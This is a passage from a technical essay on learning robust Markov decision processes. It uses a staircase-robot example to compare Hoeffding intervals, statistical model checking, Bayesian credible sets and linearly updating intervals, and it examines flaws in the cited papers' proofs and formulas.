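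The derivation treats n as fixed in advance, although the robot's own luck determines how often it tries each step. On a staircase where a fall ends the run, this is harmless. The number of attempts at step 2 depends on what happened at step 1, but not on the outcomes at step 2 itself. It can matter if the robot starts again after a fall and the owner stops after a fixed number of moves, because a failure at a step then affects how often the robot returns to it. Jaksch and colleagues deal with this by also dividing the budget among all the visit counts that are possible by time t. This only adds to the logarithm in the half-width. (Recomputing the intervals until they look good enough creates a further problem, which many later methods overlooked.)

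### How much the forecast gives away

With 20 transitions and δ = 0.01, each transition is allowed an error probability of 0.0005. Suppose the robot's observed success rate and true success probability are both exactly 80% at every step, whether it climbs slowly or quickly. The two ways of climbing are then equally good, and the true probability of reaching the top is 0.328.

| Attempts per step and way of climbing | Half-width | Lower end | Forecast | Share of true value |
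|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.204 | 0.596 | 0.075 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.736 | 0.215 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.780 | 0.288 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.794 | 0.315 | 96% |

The forecasts are far below the true value because the shortfall at each step compounds. With 100 attempts, the lower end of each interval is about a quarter below 0.8. The robot has to pass five steps, so the forecast is only about 0.745⁵, or 23%, of the true value. With 10,000 attempts, the shortfall is 2.5% per step, and the forecast is still 12% too low.

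The forecast falls further below the true probability on longer tasks. A staircase of 50 easier steps, each with success probability 0.978, has the same overall chance of 0.328. It has 200 unknown transitions, and with 10,000 attempts at each combination of step and way of climbing, the forecast is only about 0.10. This is partly because Hoeffding's half-width is the same for an event that almost always happens as for a coin toss, even though the observed frequency of the near-certain event varies much less. Intervals designed for counts of successes and failures account for this difference, so they are narrower for near-certain events.

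The worst-case forecast also assumes the largest error the interval allows, in the unfavorable direction, at all five steps. With 100 attempts, an observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.04, so a half-width of 0.204 is about five standard deviations.

The half-width depends much less on how many transitions share the budget than on the amount of data. With only one unknown transition, the half-width after 100 attempts would be 0.163 instead of 0.204. With two million, it would be 0.315. The number of transitions affects the half-width only through the square root of a logarithm, whereas halving the half-width takes four times as much data.

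For a single policy fixed in advance, counting successful deliveries works better than learning a model. If 33 of 100 complete runs succeed, a one-sided Hoeffding bound guarantees a success rate of at least about 0.18 with 99% confidence, well above 0.075. But the robot has 32 policies, one for each combination of slow and quick steps, and testing each with 100 runs would take 3,200 runs. The interval MDP covers all 32 with 1,000 attempts at single steps, because each attempt provides data for every policy that takes that step at the same speed.

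Low forecasts can also lead to worse decisions, as with the lift that works only 30% of the time. Even after 10,000 attempts at each way of climbing each step, a robust planner would take this lift, because it values the stairs at 0.288. It needs about 21,000 attempts at each before it chooses the stairs.

### Statistical model checking for MDPs

Statistical model checking simulates a system many times to bound the probability that it satisfies a property. Ashok and colleagues turned the argument above into a practical tool for MDPs where the goal is to reach a target with no time limit. The tool also handles stochastic games, in which a second player works against the first.

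An earlier algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) had a PAC guarantee for such goals without estimating transition probabilities. It averaged sampled values and updated a bound only after a very large number of samples. For a protocol model with 272 states, it would need about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update, far more than any computer could run.

Ashok and colleagues instead keep a count for every transition, which lets them tighten the bounds after a handful of samples. Their algorithm repeats the following round:

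1. Simulate a batch of runs. At each state, choose an action with the highest upper bound on the chance of reaching the target.
2. Compute a lower estimate for every observed transition: its frequency minus √(ln(1/δ_T)/(2n)), or zero if that is negative.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable success probability. Both use the lower estimates, which add up to less than one. The remaining probability counts as certain failure in the lower bound and as certain success in the upper bound.
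4. Stop if the two bounds are close enough. Otherwise start another round.

The first step explores optimistically, as MBIE and UCRL2 do, and the third computes a lower bound from the worst case over plausible models. The algorithm thus uses the same set of models to direct exploration and to guarantee the bound.

In an example from Ashok and colleagues, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. If only one of five samples reaches the target and δ_T = 0.1, the margin is 0.48. The lower estimates are then 0 for the target and 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 for the dead end, so the upper bound on success falls from 1 to 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. Brázdil's algorithm would need more than a billion steps to change that bound at all.

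The tool needs only the lower bound of each interval. If every lower bound is correct, the true distribution is among those the planner considers, because the remaining probability may go to any successor state. Dropping the upper bounds removes the factor 2 in Hoeffding's inequality. For the robot with 100 attempts, this would raise the forecast from 0.075 to 0.081.

In the grey-box setting, the tool can assign the remaining probability to an action's worst successor instead of assuming failure. This gives the robust value of an interval MDP whose upper ends are all 1. In the black-box setting, p_min implies only that an action has at most 1/p_min successors, and the tool divides the budget as if every action had that many. With p_min = 0.01, it would reserve shares for 100 successors of each climbing action, although each has only two.

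The intervals change from round to round, so δ has to cover all the rounds. Ashok and colleagues give half of δ to the first round, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so that the shares add up to δ. By the tenth round, the share is about a thousandth of δ. For the robot with 100 attempts, this smaller share would widen the intervals by about a third. Kueffner and colleagues found that most later tools reuse the full δ in every round, which invalidates the tools' proofs.

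Ashok and colleagues prove that whenever a user stops the algorithm, the resulting interval contains the true optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem doesn't limit the interval's width, and in the worst case the interval is [0, 1]. They also show that a suitable schedule of simulations makes the interval as narrow as the user wants, but this requires the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality and an infeasible number of simulations.

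The black-box proof has a gap. When every visit to a group of states has stayed inside it, the algorithm concludes that the group has no exit. According to the proof, overlooking an exit means that one of the lower estimates is too high, a mistake the error budget already covers. But with p_min = 0.01, the margin at that point is about 0.07. If all samples stayed inside by the same transition, its lower estimate is 0.93, which is correct even if 1% of attempts lead outside. Reserving half the error budget for overlooked transitions is enough to close the gap. The grey-box setting is unaffected because the tool can tell when it has seen every successor.

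For their experiments, Ashok and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and property, 11 of them MDPs and the rest games, for up to 30 minutes each:

| Outcome | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds within 0.1 of each other | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Bounds within 0.01 of each other | 15 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| No progress beyond [0, 1] | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

All the reported intervals contain the true value. Some results took little exploration. In one model with 27,766 states, for example, the grey-box version found the exact answer after visiting 7% of them.

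These results are weaker evidence of the quality of the intervals than they seem. The grey-box version found the exact answer in eight cases, and the true value is 1 in all eight. In such cases, as with the jammed door, even very wide intervals give the right answer as long as their lower ends are positive. The 272-state protocol, whose true value is 0.108, is a better test of the statistics. After 30 minutes, its bounds were 0.104 and 0.113 in the grey-box setting, and 0.069 and 0.240 in the black-box setting.

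### Valid forecasts from sets that miss the true model

The derivation ensures that 𝒫 contains P*, but a forecast can be conservative even when 𝒫 does not contain P*. Petrik and Russell object that requiring containment makes the sets larger than necessary.

Suppose the owner uses the single value 0.75 for every step. This "set" does not contain the true probability of 0.8, yet its forecast of 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.237 is conservative, and much closer to 0.328 than Hoeffding's 0.075. For a forecast to be safe, nature only needs access to a distribution that is at least as bad as the true one. Petrik and Russell make this precise. Let v̂ be the robust value function, which lists the robust value of the chosen policy from each state. The forecast is conservative if, for every state s and the action a that the policy takes there,

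min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v̂(s′) ≤ Σ P*(s, a, s′) v̂(s′).

A confidence region satisfies this inequality for every value function, including those of policies the agent will never use. With many successors, it must cover errors in many directions, though only one direction matters for v̂. For sets like those in MBIE, this puts the term 2^|S| inside the logarithm, so the data needed per state and action grows in proportion to the number of states.

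However, v̂ depends on the data. If the owner protects only the value function that the planner chooses, the selection effect returns, because the planner tends to choose one that the errors have inflated. Petrik and Russell avoid this with a Bayesian approach. They start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about P* before any data arrive, and use the data to update it to a posterior. Given the data, v̂ is fixed and only P* is uncertain, so it doesn't matter how the planner arrived at v̂.

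They propose two ways of building sets from posterior samples. The simpler one, the Bayesian credible region (BCI), centres a set on the posterior mean for each state and action, and makes it just large enough to contain the true distribution P* with posterior probability 1 − δ/(|S||A|). Suppose an action has led to three successors 3, 2 and 5 times, and the prior treats all distributions as equally likely. This prior counts as one extra observation of each successor, so the posterior mean is (4/13, 3/13, 6/13). BCI is still designed to contain P*, so it is a confidence region in Bayesian form.

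The second method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), drops that aim:

1. Start with a guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, find a level that the true expected value of the next state reaches with posterior probability 1 − δ/(|S||A|). Any distribution whose expected value is at or below this level is safe for that value function.
3. Build the smallest set that includes a safe distribution for every value function on the list so far.
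4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets. If they are also safe for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and repeat from step 2.

The loop might never end, in which case the user can fall back on BCI sets wherever the check still fails.

With 100 attempts, 80% successes and a uniform prior, both methods give the robot a lower end of about 0.66 for its success probability at each step and a forecast of about 0.12, compared with a forecast of 0.075 from Hoeffding's inequality. The two methods hardly differ because each action has only two outcomes, so there are few directions in which the estimated probabilities can be wrong.

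Petrik and Russell tested a richer case, a single action with five successors worth 1 to 5, on 200 simulated datasets at 95% confidence. BCI gave tighter forecasts than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF gave tighter ones still. RSVF's forecasts were too high about 5% of the time, as intended, while the Hoeffding and BCI forecasts were never too high, even though 5% was permitted. Planning with the average model came closest to the true values but gave no meaningful protection.

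They then tried two complete MDPs. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem for exploration, they used an uninformative prior. BCI was only slightly better than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF was clearly better than both. The second problem models a growing animal population that a manager can treat at a cost. Its prior came from an ecological growth equation, which helped BCI. No robust method's forecast was too high in either problem, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. One reason is that it still divides the budget among all states and actions.

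They measure tightness as the distance between the forecast and the value of the best possible policy. This distance grows if the forecast is too low or the policy is not optimal, and the results do not show how much RSVF improved each.

In the single-action tests, Petrik and Russell also drew the true model from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so these tests can't show what happens when the prior is wrong. The theorem doesn't cover that case either, because the Bayesian guarantee is a statement about the posterior, which depends on the prior. Hoeffding's guarantee, by contrast, holds for every possible P*.

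Suppose the manufacturer claims that the robot manages 95% of steps, and the owner gives this claim the weight of 200 attempts. She then observes 80 successes in 100 attempts at each step. Her posterior mean is 0.9, and the lower end of her interval at the required confidence is about 0.84. The forecast for the stairs is about 0.42, well above the true 0.328 and just above the lift's 0.4, so the robot takes the stairs. Under her posterior, the chance that this forecast is too high is at most 1%.

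More data would correct the mistake. After 10,000 attempts at each step, the brochure's 200 have little effect, and the forecast is a conservative 0.31. But with that much data, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.288 without a prior. The Bayesian sets help most when data are scarce, which is also when a wrong prior does the most harm.

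## Learning that can stop at any time: how linearly updating intervals work (2022)

Hoeffding's inequality gives the staircase robot a guaranteed but low forecast. After 100 attempts at each step, 80 of them successful, the forecast is 0.075, while the true success probability is 0.328. Suilen and colleagues use a Bayesian rule, linearly updating intervals (LUI), whose intervals narrow much faster. With the same data, LUI gives a forecast of 0.203, but no theorem guarantees that this forecast is conservative.

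### The anytime loop

The method needs a goal, known support and a true MDP that the agent can run repeatedly. It then works in a loop:

1. **Start with a prior.** Give every uncertain transition the interval [ε, 1 − ε], with ε = 0.0001 in the experiments.
2. **Plan.** Compute the robust policy and its robust value on the current interval MDP.
3. **Stop or continue.** If the user has set a threshold, such as a success probability of at least 0.3, the program can compare the robust value with it and stop automatically. If the goal is simply to do as well as possible, the user has to decide, because the program can't tell whether a better policy exists.
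4. **Explore.** Compute the policy that is best under the most favourable probabilities, and follow it in the true MDP for one or more trajectories.
5. **Update.** Use the new counts to revise the intervals, then return to step 2.

The user can interrupt this loop at any point and take away the latest interval MDP, robust policy and forecast.

Suppose the robot's owner doesn't know how reliable the lift is either. Before any data arrive, the best case for the stairs is 0.9999⁵ ≈ 0.9995 and the best case for the lift is 0.9999, so the robot explores the lift first. If it gets stranded, the upper end of the lift's interval drops and the robot tries the stairs next. The robust policy is chosen using the lower ends instead, 10⁻²⁰ for the stairs and 0.0001 for the lift, so it takes the lift.

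While exploring, the robot ends each run as soon as it reaches a state where success is certain or impossible, since nothing that happens afterwards affects the result. It therefore collects data only on transitions that matter for reaching the target.

The batches of data grow over time. As in UCRL2, an iteration ends when some count has doubled. In the published pseudocode, an action that the robot has never tried also counts as doubled, because its old and new counts are both zero. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would therefore update after every trajectory until the robot had tried every action in every state.

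The statistical model checker of Ashok and colleagues also alternates between exploring and planning, and it gives a guaranteed bound whenever it is stopped. The method of Suilen and colleagues is "anytime" only in the sense that it always has a policy and a forecast available. How far the user can trust the forecast depends on the update in step 5.

### From a set of priors to an interval

Linearly updating intervals (LUI) come from Walter and Augustin's *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (2009), which addresses a weakness of ordinary Bayesian updating.

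A common way to express a belief about an unknown probability is a beta distribution, which has a mean y and a strength n. The strength works like a number of imaginary observations behind the belief. After k hits in N real observations, the new mean is

(n·y + k) / (n + N),

and the new strength is n + N. The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the observed frequency k/N. For actions with more than two successors, the Dirichlet distribution works in the same way.

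Suppose an engineer believes that a step succeeds with probability 0.75, with a strength of 50, and then sees only 10 successes in 50 attempts. The new mean is 0.475, halfway between 0.75 and 0.2. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, object that the updated distribution is quite narrow, as though the engineer had become more certain. But either her belief is badly wrong or the sample is unrepresentative, and she doesn't know which. Statisticians call this a prior-data conflict.

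Walter and Augustin's remedy is to start with every belief whose mean lies in an interval [l, u] and whose strength lies in [n_min, n_max]. Bayes' rule updates each belief separately, and the new interval runs from the lowest to the highest of the resulting means.

The strength has to vary for this to help. Walter and Coolen show that with a single strength n, the new width is n(u − l)/(n + N), whatever the data. If both the mean and the strength vary, the range of conclusions also depends on how surprising the data are. In an example about component lifetimes, *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) reports that the range was about as wide after two surprising observations as it was before.

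There is no need to update every belief in the set, because two of them determine the new ends. The lowest new mean always starts from l. If the observed frequency is at or above l, the data pull this mean upwards, and the strongest prior resists most. If the frequency is below l, the data pull it downwards, and the weakest prior gives way most. The same reasoning applies to u, so the rule is:

| New end | Condition | Formula |
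|---|---|---|
| Lower | k/N ≥ l | (n_max·l + k) / (n_max + N) |
| Lower | k/N < l (conflict) | (n_min·l + k) / (n_min + N) |
| Upper | k/N ≤ u | (n_max·u + k) / (n_max + N) |
| Upper | k/N > u (conflict) | (n_min·u + k) / (n_min + N) |

Both ends of the strength interval then grow by N, and the result becomes the prior for the next batch. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) give the rule in this form and credit it to Walter and Augustin. They used it to check the safety of an underwater vehicle during its mission, with a policy that a separate planner had already chosen. Suilen and colleagues also use the intervals to choose the policy.

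Their experiments give every uncertain transition a strength of [5, 10]. As long as there is no conflict, the new interval is almost exactly

[ k/(N + 10), (k + 10)/(N + 10) ].

The lower end is the frequency the owner would have seen after ten more attempts that all failed, and the upper end is the frequency after ten more that all succeeded. If she enters the twenty lucky runs on the staircase as one batch, she gets these intervals:

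| Step | Successes | Attempts | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | [0.600, 0.933] |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | [0.571, 0.929] |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | [0.539, 0.923] |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | [0.500, 0.917] |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | [0.455, 0.909] |

The robust value of the stairs is about 0.042, the product of the intervals' lower ends. This is conservative and far below the plug-in forecast of 0.5. Hoeffding intervals for the same data, with an error budget of 0.01 for the ten transitions, would give a robust value of only 0.007.

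### A conflict worked through

Suilen and colleagues state that LUI can widen an interval again when new data contradict it. That depends on a detail of the update rule where their paper differs from its source.

Suppose the owner starts with the interval [0.70, 0.80] for success on a step, and therefore [0.20, 0.30] for a fall. The strength is [50, 100]. The robot then succeeds in only 10 of the next 50 attempts.

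Walter and Augustin's rule sets the strength separately for each end of the interval. The observed frequency of 0.2 is below the lower end, so the lower end uses the smaller strength and becomes (50 × 0.70 + 10)/100 = 0.45. The frequency isn't above the upper end, so the upper end uses the larger strength and becomes (100 × 0.80 + 10)/150 = 0.60. The interval widens from 0.10 to 0.15, and Walter and Coolen's general formula for the width gives the same result.

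The rule that Suilen and colleagues print tests all successors of an action together. If any successor's frequency is below the lower end of its interval, every successor's lower end uses the weaker strength. The same applies to the upper ends if any frequency is above its upper end. In the example, falls make up 80% of the outcomes, above their upper end of 0.30, so the upper end for success also uses the weaker strength and becomes (50 × 0.80 + 10)/100 = 0.50.

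| | Success | Fall | Width of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data | [0.70, 0.80] | [0.20, 0.30] | 0.10 |
| Separate test for each end | [0.45, 0.60] | [0.40, 0.55] | 0.15 |
| Joint test for all successors | [0.45, 0.50] | [0.50, 0.55] | 0.05 |

So after data that flatly contradict the owner's belief, the joint test halves the interval's width. The interval is then narrower than the 0.067 it would have been if the data had agreed with her.

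The paper's June 2023 revision still has the joint test. The README for Suilen, Simão and Parker's code doesn't specify which test the program uses. If the program tests each end separately, only the printed formula is wrong.

The difference already matters at the first observation. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) points out that a prior expressing near-ignorance can't really conflict with data, and concludes that both ends then use the greater strength. But after a single success, the frequency of success is 1, just above 0.9999, and the frequency of falls is 0, just below 0.0001. The joint test treats this as a conflict for every end, so the lower end for success jumps to 0.167, compared with 0.091 under separate tests. If the true probability of success is 0.1, the robot has a one in ten chance of succeeding on its first attempt, after which the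 joint test's interval excludes the true value.

A small batch can produce a conflict even when the interval is correct. An update happens when any one action reaches its quota, so other actions may have only one new observation. The observed frequency is then 0 or 1, which conflicts with any interval strictly between those values.

### Intervals that fit together

A planner can use the updated intervals only if they allow at least one probability distribution for every action. Suilen and colleagues give two theorems about this, which they call closure properties.

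By the first, if 0 < l ≤ u ≤ 1 before an update, the same holds afterwards. The lower end never reaches zero, because its numerator contains the positive term n·l even if k is zero. The model therefore preserves the known support, since no amount of data can remove a transition.

The second theorem guarantees that after an update, the lower ends of an action's intervals add up to at most 1 and the upper ends to at least 1, so some distribution fits between them. It also guarantees that both sums move closer to 1 if there is no conflict.

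When all successors of an action use the same strength n, the proof takes one line. The counts add up to N, so if the upper ends added up to U before the update, they add up to

(n·U + N) / (n + N)

afterwards. This is a weighted average of U and 1, so it can't fall below 1 if U was at least 1. The argument for the lower ends is the same. Separate tests also preserve the property, because they can only push the ends further apart than the greater strength alone would.

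The printed proof for the conflict case contains an error. In the appendix of *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Supplementary Material)*, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) correctly state that k/N ≤ u for successors without a conflict, but infer N ≤ k/u instead of N ≥ k/u. They then derive that a conflict increases the sum of the upper ends, whereas in the worked example this sum falls from 1.10 to 1.05.

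The theorem still holds if all successors of an action have the same strength interval, as they do in the experiments. But the definition allows these intervals to differ, and then the theorem can fail. Suppose an action has two successors, with upper ends of 0.6 and 0.5 and fixed strengths of 1,000 and 1. If 90 of 100 samples go to the first, the new upper ends are 0.627 and 0.104. These sum to 0.731, which is less than 1, so no probability distribution fits the intervals.

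The weighted average also shows that under the joint test, with a shared strength interval, the total width of an action's intervals shrinks with every update, whether or not there is a conflict, because the sum of the upper ends never rises and the sum of the lower ends never falls. If an action has two outcomes and starts from [ε, 1 − ε], its two intervals always have equal widths, so neither can widen. Actions in the paper's chain and betting benchmarks have at most two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, one interval can widen, but only if the others narrow by more in total.

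Would separate tests make the claim true? For the owner's interval of [0.70, 0.80] they do, if the surprise is large enough. Zhao and colleagues state that a conflict makes the interval wider, but Walter and Coolen's formula implies that this happens only if the observed frequency is further outside the interval than

(u − l)(n_min + N) / (n_max − n_min).

In the example, this distance is 0.1 × 100/50 = 0.2, so the interval widens only if the robot succeeds fewer than 25 times in 50. With 32 successes there is still a conflict, but the interval narrows to [0.67, 0.75].

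Under the experiments' settings, even separate tests would never widen an interval. After M observations, an interval that began as [0.0001, 0.9999] with strength [5, 10] is still at least about 10/(10 + M) wide. For N further observations to widen it, their frequency would have to fall outside the interval by more than 2(5 + M + N)/(10 + M), which is impossible because this distance is always greater than 1. An interval can widen only with a more informative prior, or with the cap on strength that Suilen and colleagues add for environments that change.

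The weaker claim, that LUI recovers from a bad interval in the long run, is still correct, because an interval can move without widening. In the worked example, both rules shift the interval a long way towards 0.2, and further data would bring it closer. If the true MDP stays fixed, both ends of the interval converge to the true probability as the number of observations goes to infinity.

### How often the interval contains the truth

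Convergence doesn't imply that the interval contains the true probability at any particular time. The more data LUI has, the less often its interval contains that probability.

Without conflicts, the interval's width is about 10/N for large N, but the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. For an event with probability 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√N. After 10,000 observations, the interval extends only about 0.0005 to either side of its centre, a tenth of the standard error of 0.005. Its chance of containing 0.5 is then 8% by a normal approximation and 7% by an exact calculation.

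| Observations | Half-width of the interval | Standard error | Chance that the interval contains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.016 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 2% |

These figures assume that all observations arrive in one batch. If they arrive in several batches, chance conflicts occur, and under the joint test each conflict narrows the interval further, to a minimum of about 5/N.

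The reason is that a LUI interval is a range of means. Each belief in the set is a distribution that still has a standard deviation of about 0.005 after 10,000 observations, but LUI keeps only its mean. The width of the interval therefore measures how much the means from different priors still differ. These means soon become almost identical, even though they may be slightly wrong. Alongside the range of means, Walter and Coolen plot the union of the credible intervals of all the beliefs, which includes the spread.

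A larger strength would help only for a while. For the interval to contain 0.5 with 99% probability after 10,000 observations, the upper strength would have to be about 265 instead of 10. With four times as much data, it would have to be roughly twice that. No fixed strength is enough for every sample size, so LUI can't have a PAC guarantee that holds as data accumulate. Meggendorfer and colleagues also state in their survey of statistical methods that using linearly updating intervals precludes PAC guarantees.

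A forecast can be conservative even if most of its intervals miss the truth, so the effect on the robot's forecast has to be worked out separately. Suppose it climbs each step in one fixed way, with a true success probability of 0.8 per step. The two forecast columns assume that exactly 80% of attempts succeed, and the last column allows for chance:

| Attempts per step | Hoeffding forecast | LUI forecast | Chance that the LUI forecast is too high |
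|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.203 | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.312 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.288 | 0.326 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.315 | 0.328 | 44% |

With 100 attempts, LUI's forecast is almost three times the Hoeffding forecast and almost certainly conservative. The ten imaginary failures lower the estimate for each step by about 9%, and luck on five steps is very unlikely to offset this. As data accumulate, the ten failures matter less, and the forecast approaches the plug-in forecast, which is too high about half the time for a fixed policy. If the planner also chooses among many policies, the selection effect makes overestimates even more likely.

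After 10,000 attempts per step, the forecast almost never exceeds the true value by more than one percentage point. That may be good enough for an owner who wants to know roughly how well the robot will do, and LUI gives her a much better estimate than Hoeffding's inequality does. But if she has to certify that the success probability is at least 0.326, she can't use a method that has a one in three chance of being wrong.

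### The variant with a guarantee

For users who need a guarantee, Suilen and colleagues offer a second way to update the intervals, based on Hoeffding's inequality. They state that the true MDP lies within the learned interval MDP with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the error budget, but the formula in the version published in 2022 doesn't support this claim.

The published text computes the half-width for a single transition and then divides it by the number of transitions, whereas the union bound divides the error probability γ by that number. As the number of transitions grows, the union bound makes each interval slightly wider, but the published formula makes each one much narrower.

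With γ = 0.01, the formulas give these half-widths for the staircase with two ways of climbing, and for the paper's benchmark of a robot on a slippery grid:

| | Staircase: 20 transitions, 100 attempts each | Grid: 1,450 transitions, 10,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.008 | 0.00001 |
| Union bound | 0.204 | 0.025 |
| Standard error of a frequency | 0.040 | 0.005 |

On the grid, the published intervals would be more than 2,000 times too narrow and would almost never contain the true probability. They would be far narrower than even LUI intervals, whose half-width would be 0.0005.

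Suilen and colleagues built their program on PRISM, whose website lists a later version of their paper with a small fix. In the June 2023 version, they divide γ by the number of transitions and acknowledge the published error in a footnote. With this correction, the argument is the standard one from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

A smaller gap remains because Hoeffding's inequality applies to an interval centred on the observed frequency k/N, while Suilen and colleagues centre theirs on a Bayesian point estimate. In the experiments, the prior adds nine imaginary observations of every successor, so 80 successes in 100 attempts give an estimate of 89/118 ≈ 0.754. The prior pulls every estimate towards an even split, which makes the forecast more cautious if the good outcome is likely and less cautious if it is unlikely. Because of this shift, the guarantee does not strictly follow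 from Hoeffding's inequality alone, although for large samples the shift is much smaller than the interval's half-width.

The loop also reuses the full γ in every iteration, so the guarantee covers only one look at the data.

### Probabilities below the floor

Both variants keep the lower end of every interval above zero. Suilen and colleagues say that ε need not be smaller than the smallest positive probability in the true MDP, and they don't assume that this probability is known. However, if a true probability is below ε, the initial interval excludes it.

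Suppose each push on the jammed door at the top of the stairs has a one in a million chance of opening it, and ε is 0.0001. If the robot can push forever and nothing else can happen, the mistake is harmless because the door eventually opens either way.

If the robot has only 1,000 pushes, its true chance of getting through is 0.001. In the model's worst case, each push has a 0.0001 probability of opening the door, which gives the robot a 0.095 chance of getting through, so the first forecast is 95 times too high. The same problem can occur with unlimited pushes if each push may also break the robot, because the result then depends on how likely a push is to open the door compared with breaking the robot.

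Under LUI, enough data removes the problem. A frequency of zero conflicts with any positive lower end, so after N pushes without success the lower end is 5ε/(5 + N). After 496 failed pushes, the lower end is below one in a million, and the interval contains the true probability.

In the Hoeffding variant, the floor is permanent because the interval's lower end is the larger of ε and the estimate minus the half-width. It stays at 0.0001 or above however often the door fails to open, so the true MDP is never inside the learned interval MDP and the guarantee fails for every γ. The guarantee therefore requires every possible transition to have a probability of at least ε, which the paper doesn't assume. Ashok and colleagues need a similar lower bound, p_min, but only in the black-box setting.

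## What the 2022 experiments measured, and how to check a prediction

LUI's intervals come without a guarantee, so the claim that its forecasts are conservative rests on experiments. Suilen and colleagues ran LUI and three other learners on six small environments whose true probabilities they knew, so they could calculate each robust policy's performance in the true MDP and compare it with the forecast. The staircase robot's owner can't do this calculation, but she can test a finished policy on fresh runs.

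### Six environments and four learners

| Environment | What happens | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 30 states in a row. Every action moves one state forward or back to the start, and the three actions move forward with probability 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. | Reach the end in as few steps as possible |
| Aircraft | An aircraft changes altitude as intended with probability 0.8 while another approaches and moves at random. | Pass without a collision |
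| Grid | A robot on a slippery 10-by-10 grid moves in the intended direction with probability 0.55. | Reach a corner without entering a trap |
| Bandit | 99 actions succeed with probability 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 0.99. | Succeed |
| Favourable betting | A player starts with 10 coins and makes six bets of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 coins. Each bet wins with probability 0.8. | End with as many coins as possible |
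| Unfavourable betting | The same game, but each bet wins with probability 0.2. | The same |

The four learners differ in how they turn counts into a model:

- **LUI** starts from [0.0001, 0.9999] with a strength of [5, 10].
- **PAC intervals** are the Hoeffding variant, with an error budget of 0.01.
- **Point estimates** have no interval. They include nine imaginary observations of every outcome.
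- **UCRL2** explores optimistically as usual, but its policy and forecast come from the worst case over its intervals.

PAC and UCRL2 centre their intervals on the same point estimates. Each learner collected up to a million trajectories per environment, and Suilen and colleagues repeated every experiment 100 times. After each update they recorded the robust policy's true value and its estimation error. They plotted the averages over the 100 runs with a 95% confidence interval.

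### How good the policies were

Suilen and colleagues report that LUI was the first to find an optimal policy in all six environments. PAC did about as well on the chain and the grid, and UCRL2 was the slowest.

Mistakes increase the number of steps most in the chain. The best policy needs about 68 steps on average. Changing it to use the 0.05 action in the last state before the goal raises the average to about 1,300, because nearly every attempt at that state sends the agent back to the start. Making the same mistake in the last two states raises the average to about 24,000.

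All three interval methods made such mistakes. LUI and PAC began picking wrong actions around the fifth trajectory and recovered after about 100. UCRL2 began around the thousandth and recovered only after 100,000. Suilen and colleagues suspect bad estimates for states late in the chain. Under LUI's published update rule, one lucky attempt is enough to cause such a mistake. It raises the lower bound on an action's probability of moving forward from 0.0001 to 0.167, so the robust planner prefers that action to any it has not yet tried, even if the true probability is 0.05.

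Suilen and colleagues attribute UCRL2's slowness to its broader exploration, but their adaptation also made its intervals very wide. The original UCRL2 limits the total deviation of a distribution to a radius r, so no single probability can be off by more than r/2. The adaptation allows every single probability to be off by r, so its intervals are at least twice as wide as the original sets require.

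UCRL2's formula also gives a very large r to begin with. After 100,000 steps on the chain, r is below 1 only for actions tried more than about 7,500 times. With fewer attempts, the interval allows almost any probability. A correct Hoeffding interval for the same chain has a half-width below 1 after six attempts. The experiment therefore shows that very wide intervals delay learning, but it is not a fair test of UCRL2's original sets.

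The structure of the unfavourable betting game favours robust planners. The best policy is to never bet and keep the 10 coins. Before it has learned anything, a robust planner treats every bet as almost certain to lose, so it doesn't bet either, and its predicted and true values are both exactly 10.

The policy learned with LUI rarely changes in this game. The lower end of LUI's interval for the win probability can exceed one half only if wins outnumber losses by at least five. When the true win probability is 0.2, the chance that this ever happens for a given bet is about one in a thousand.

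Point estimates did badly in this game and needed almost 10,000 trajectories to recover, partly because of the imaginary observations. With nine wins and nine losses, the learner initially estimates that every bet is fair. If it bets all 10 coins once and then stops, it predicts an average of 10 coins, but the true average is 4. A single early win raises the estimated chance of winning to 10/19, or 0.526, which makes the bet look profitable. A prior that matched the true odds would have avoided this initial error, so the game doesn't separate the effect of having no intervals from the effect of a poor prior.

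The published formula makes the PAC intervals far too narrow, and the program probably used wider ones. After one win in this game, the formula would give a half-width of about 0.001, so the lower end of the interval would stay above one half and the robust planner would bet. But Suilen and colleagues report that the PAC learner never switched to a suboptimal policy. The footnote that corrects the formula doesn't mention any new experiments.

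### How often the forecasts were too high

Point estimates were the most likely to promise too much. Suilen and colleagues found that all three interval methods were conservative "in general, though some exceptions exist", and refer to the full results in their appendix. The text doesn't list the exceptions, but the scales of the error plots narrow them down:

| Environment | Labelled range of the estimation error |
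|---|---|
| Aircraft | −0.25 to 0 |
| Grid | −0.35 to 0 |
| Favourable betting | −17.5 to 0 coins |
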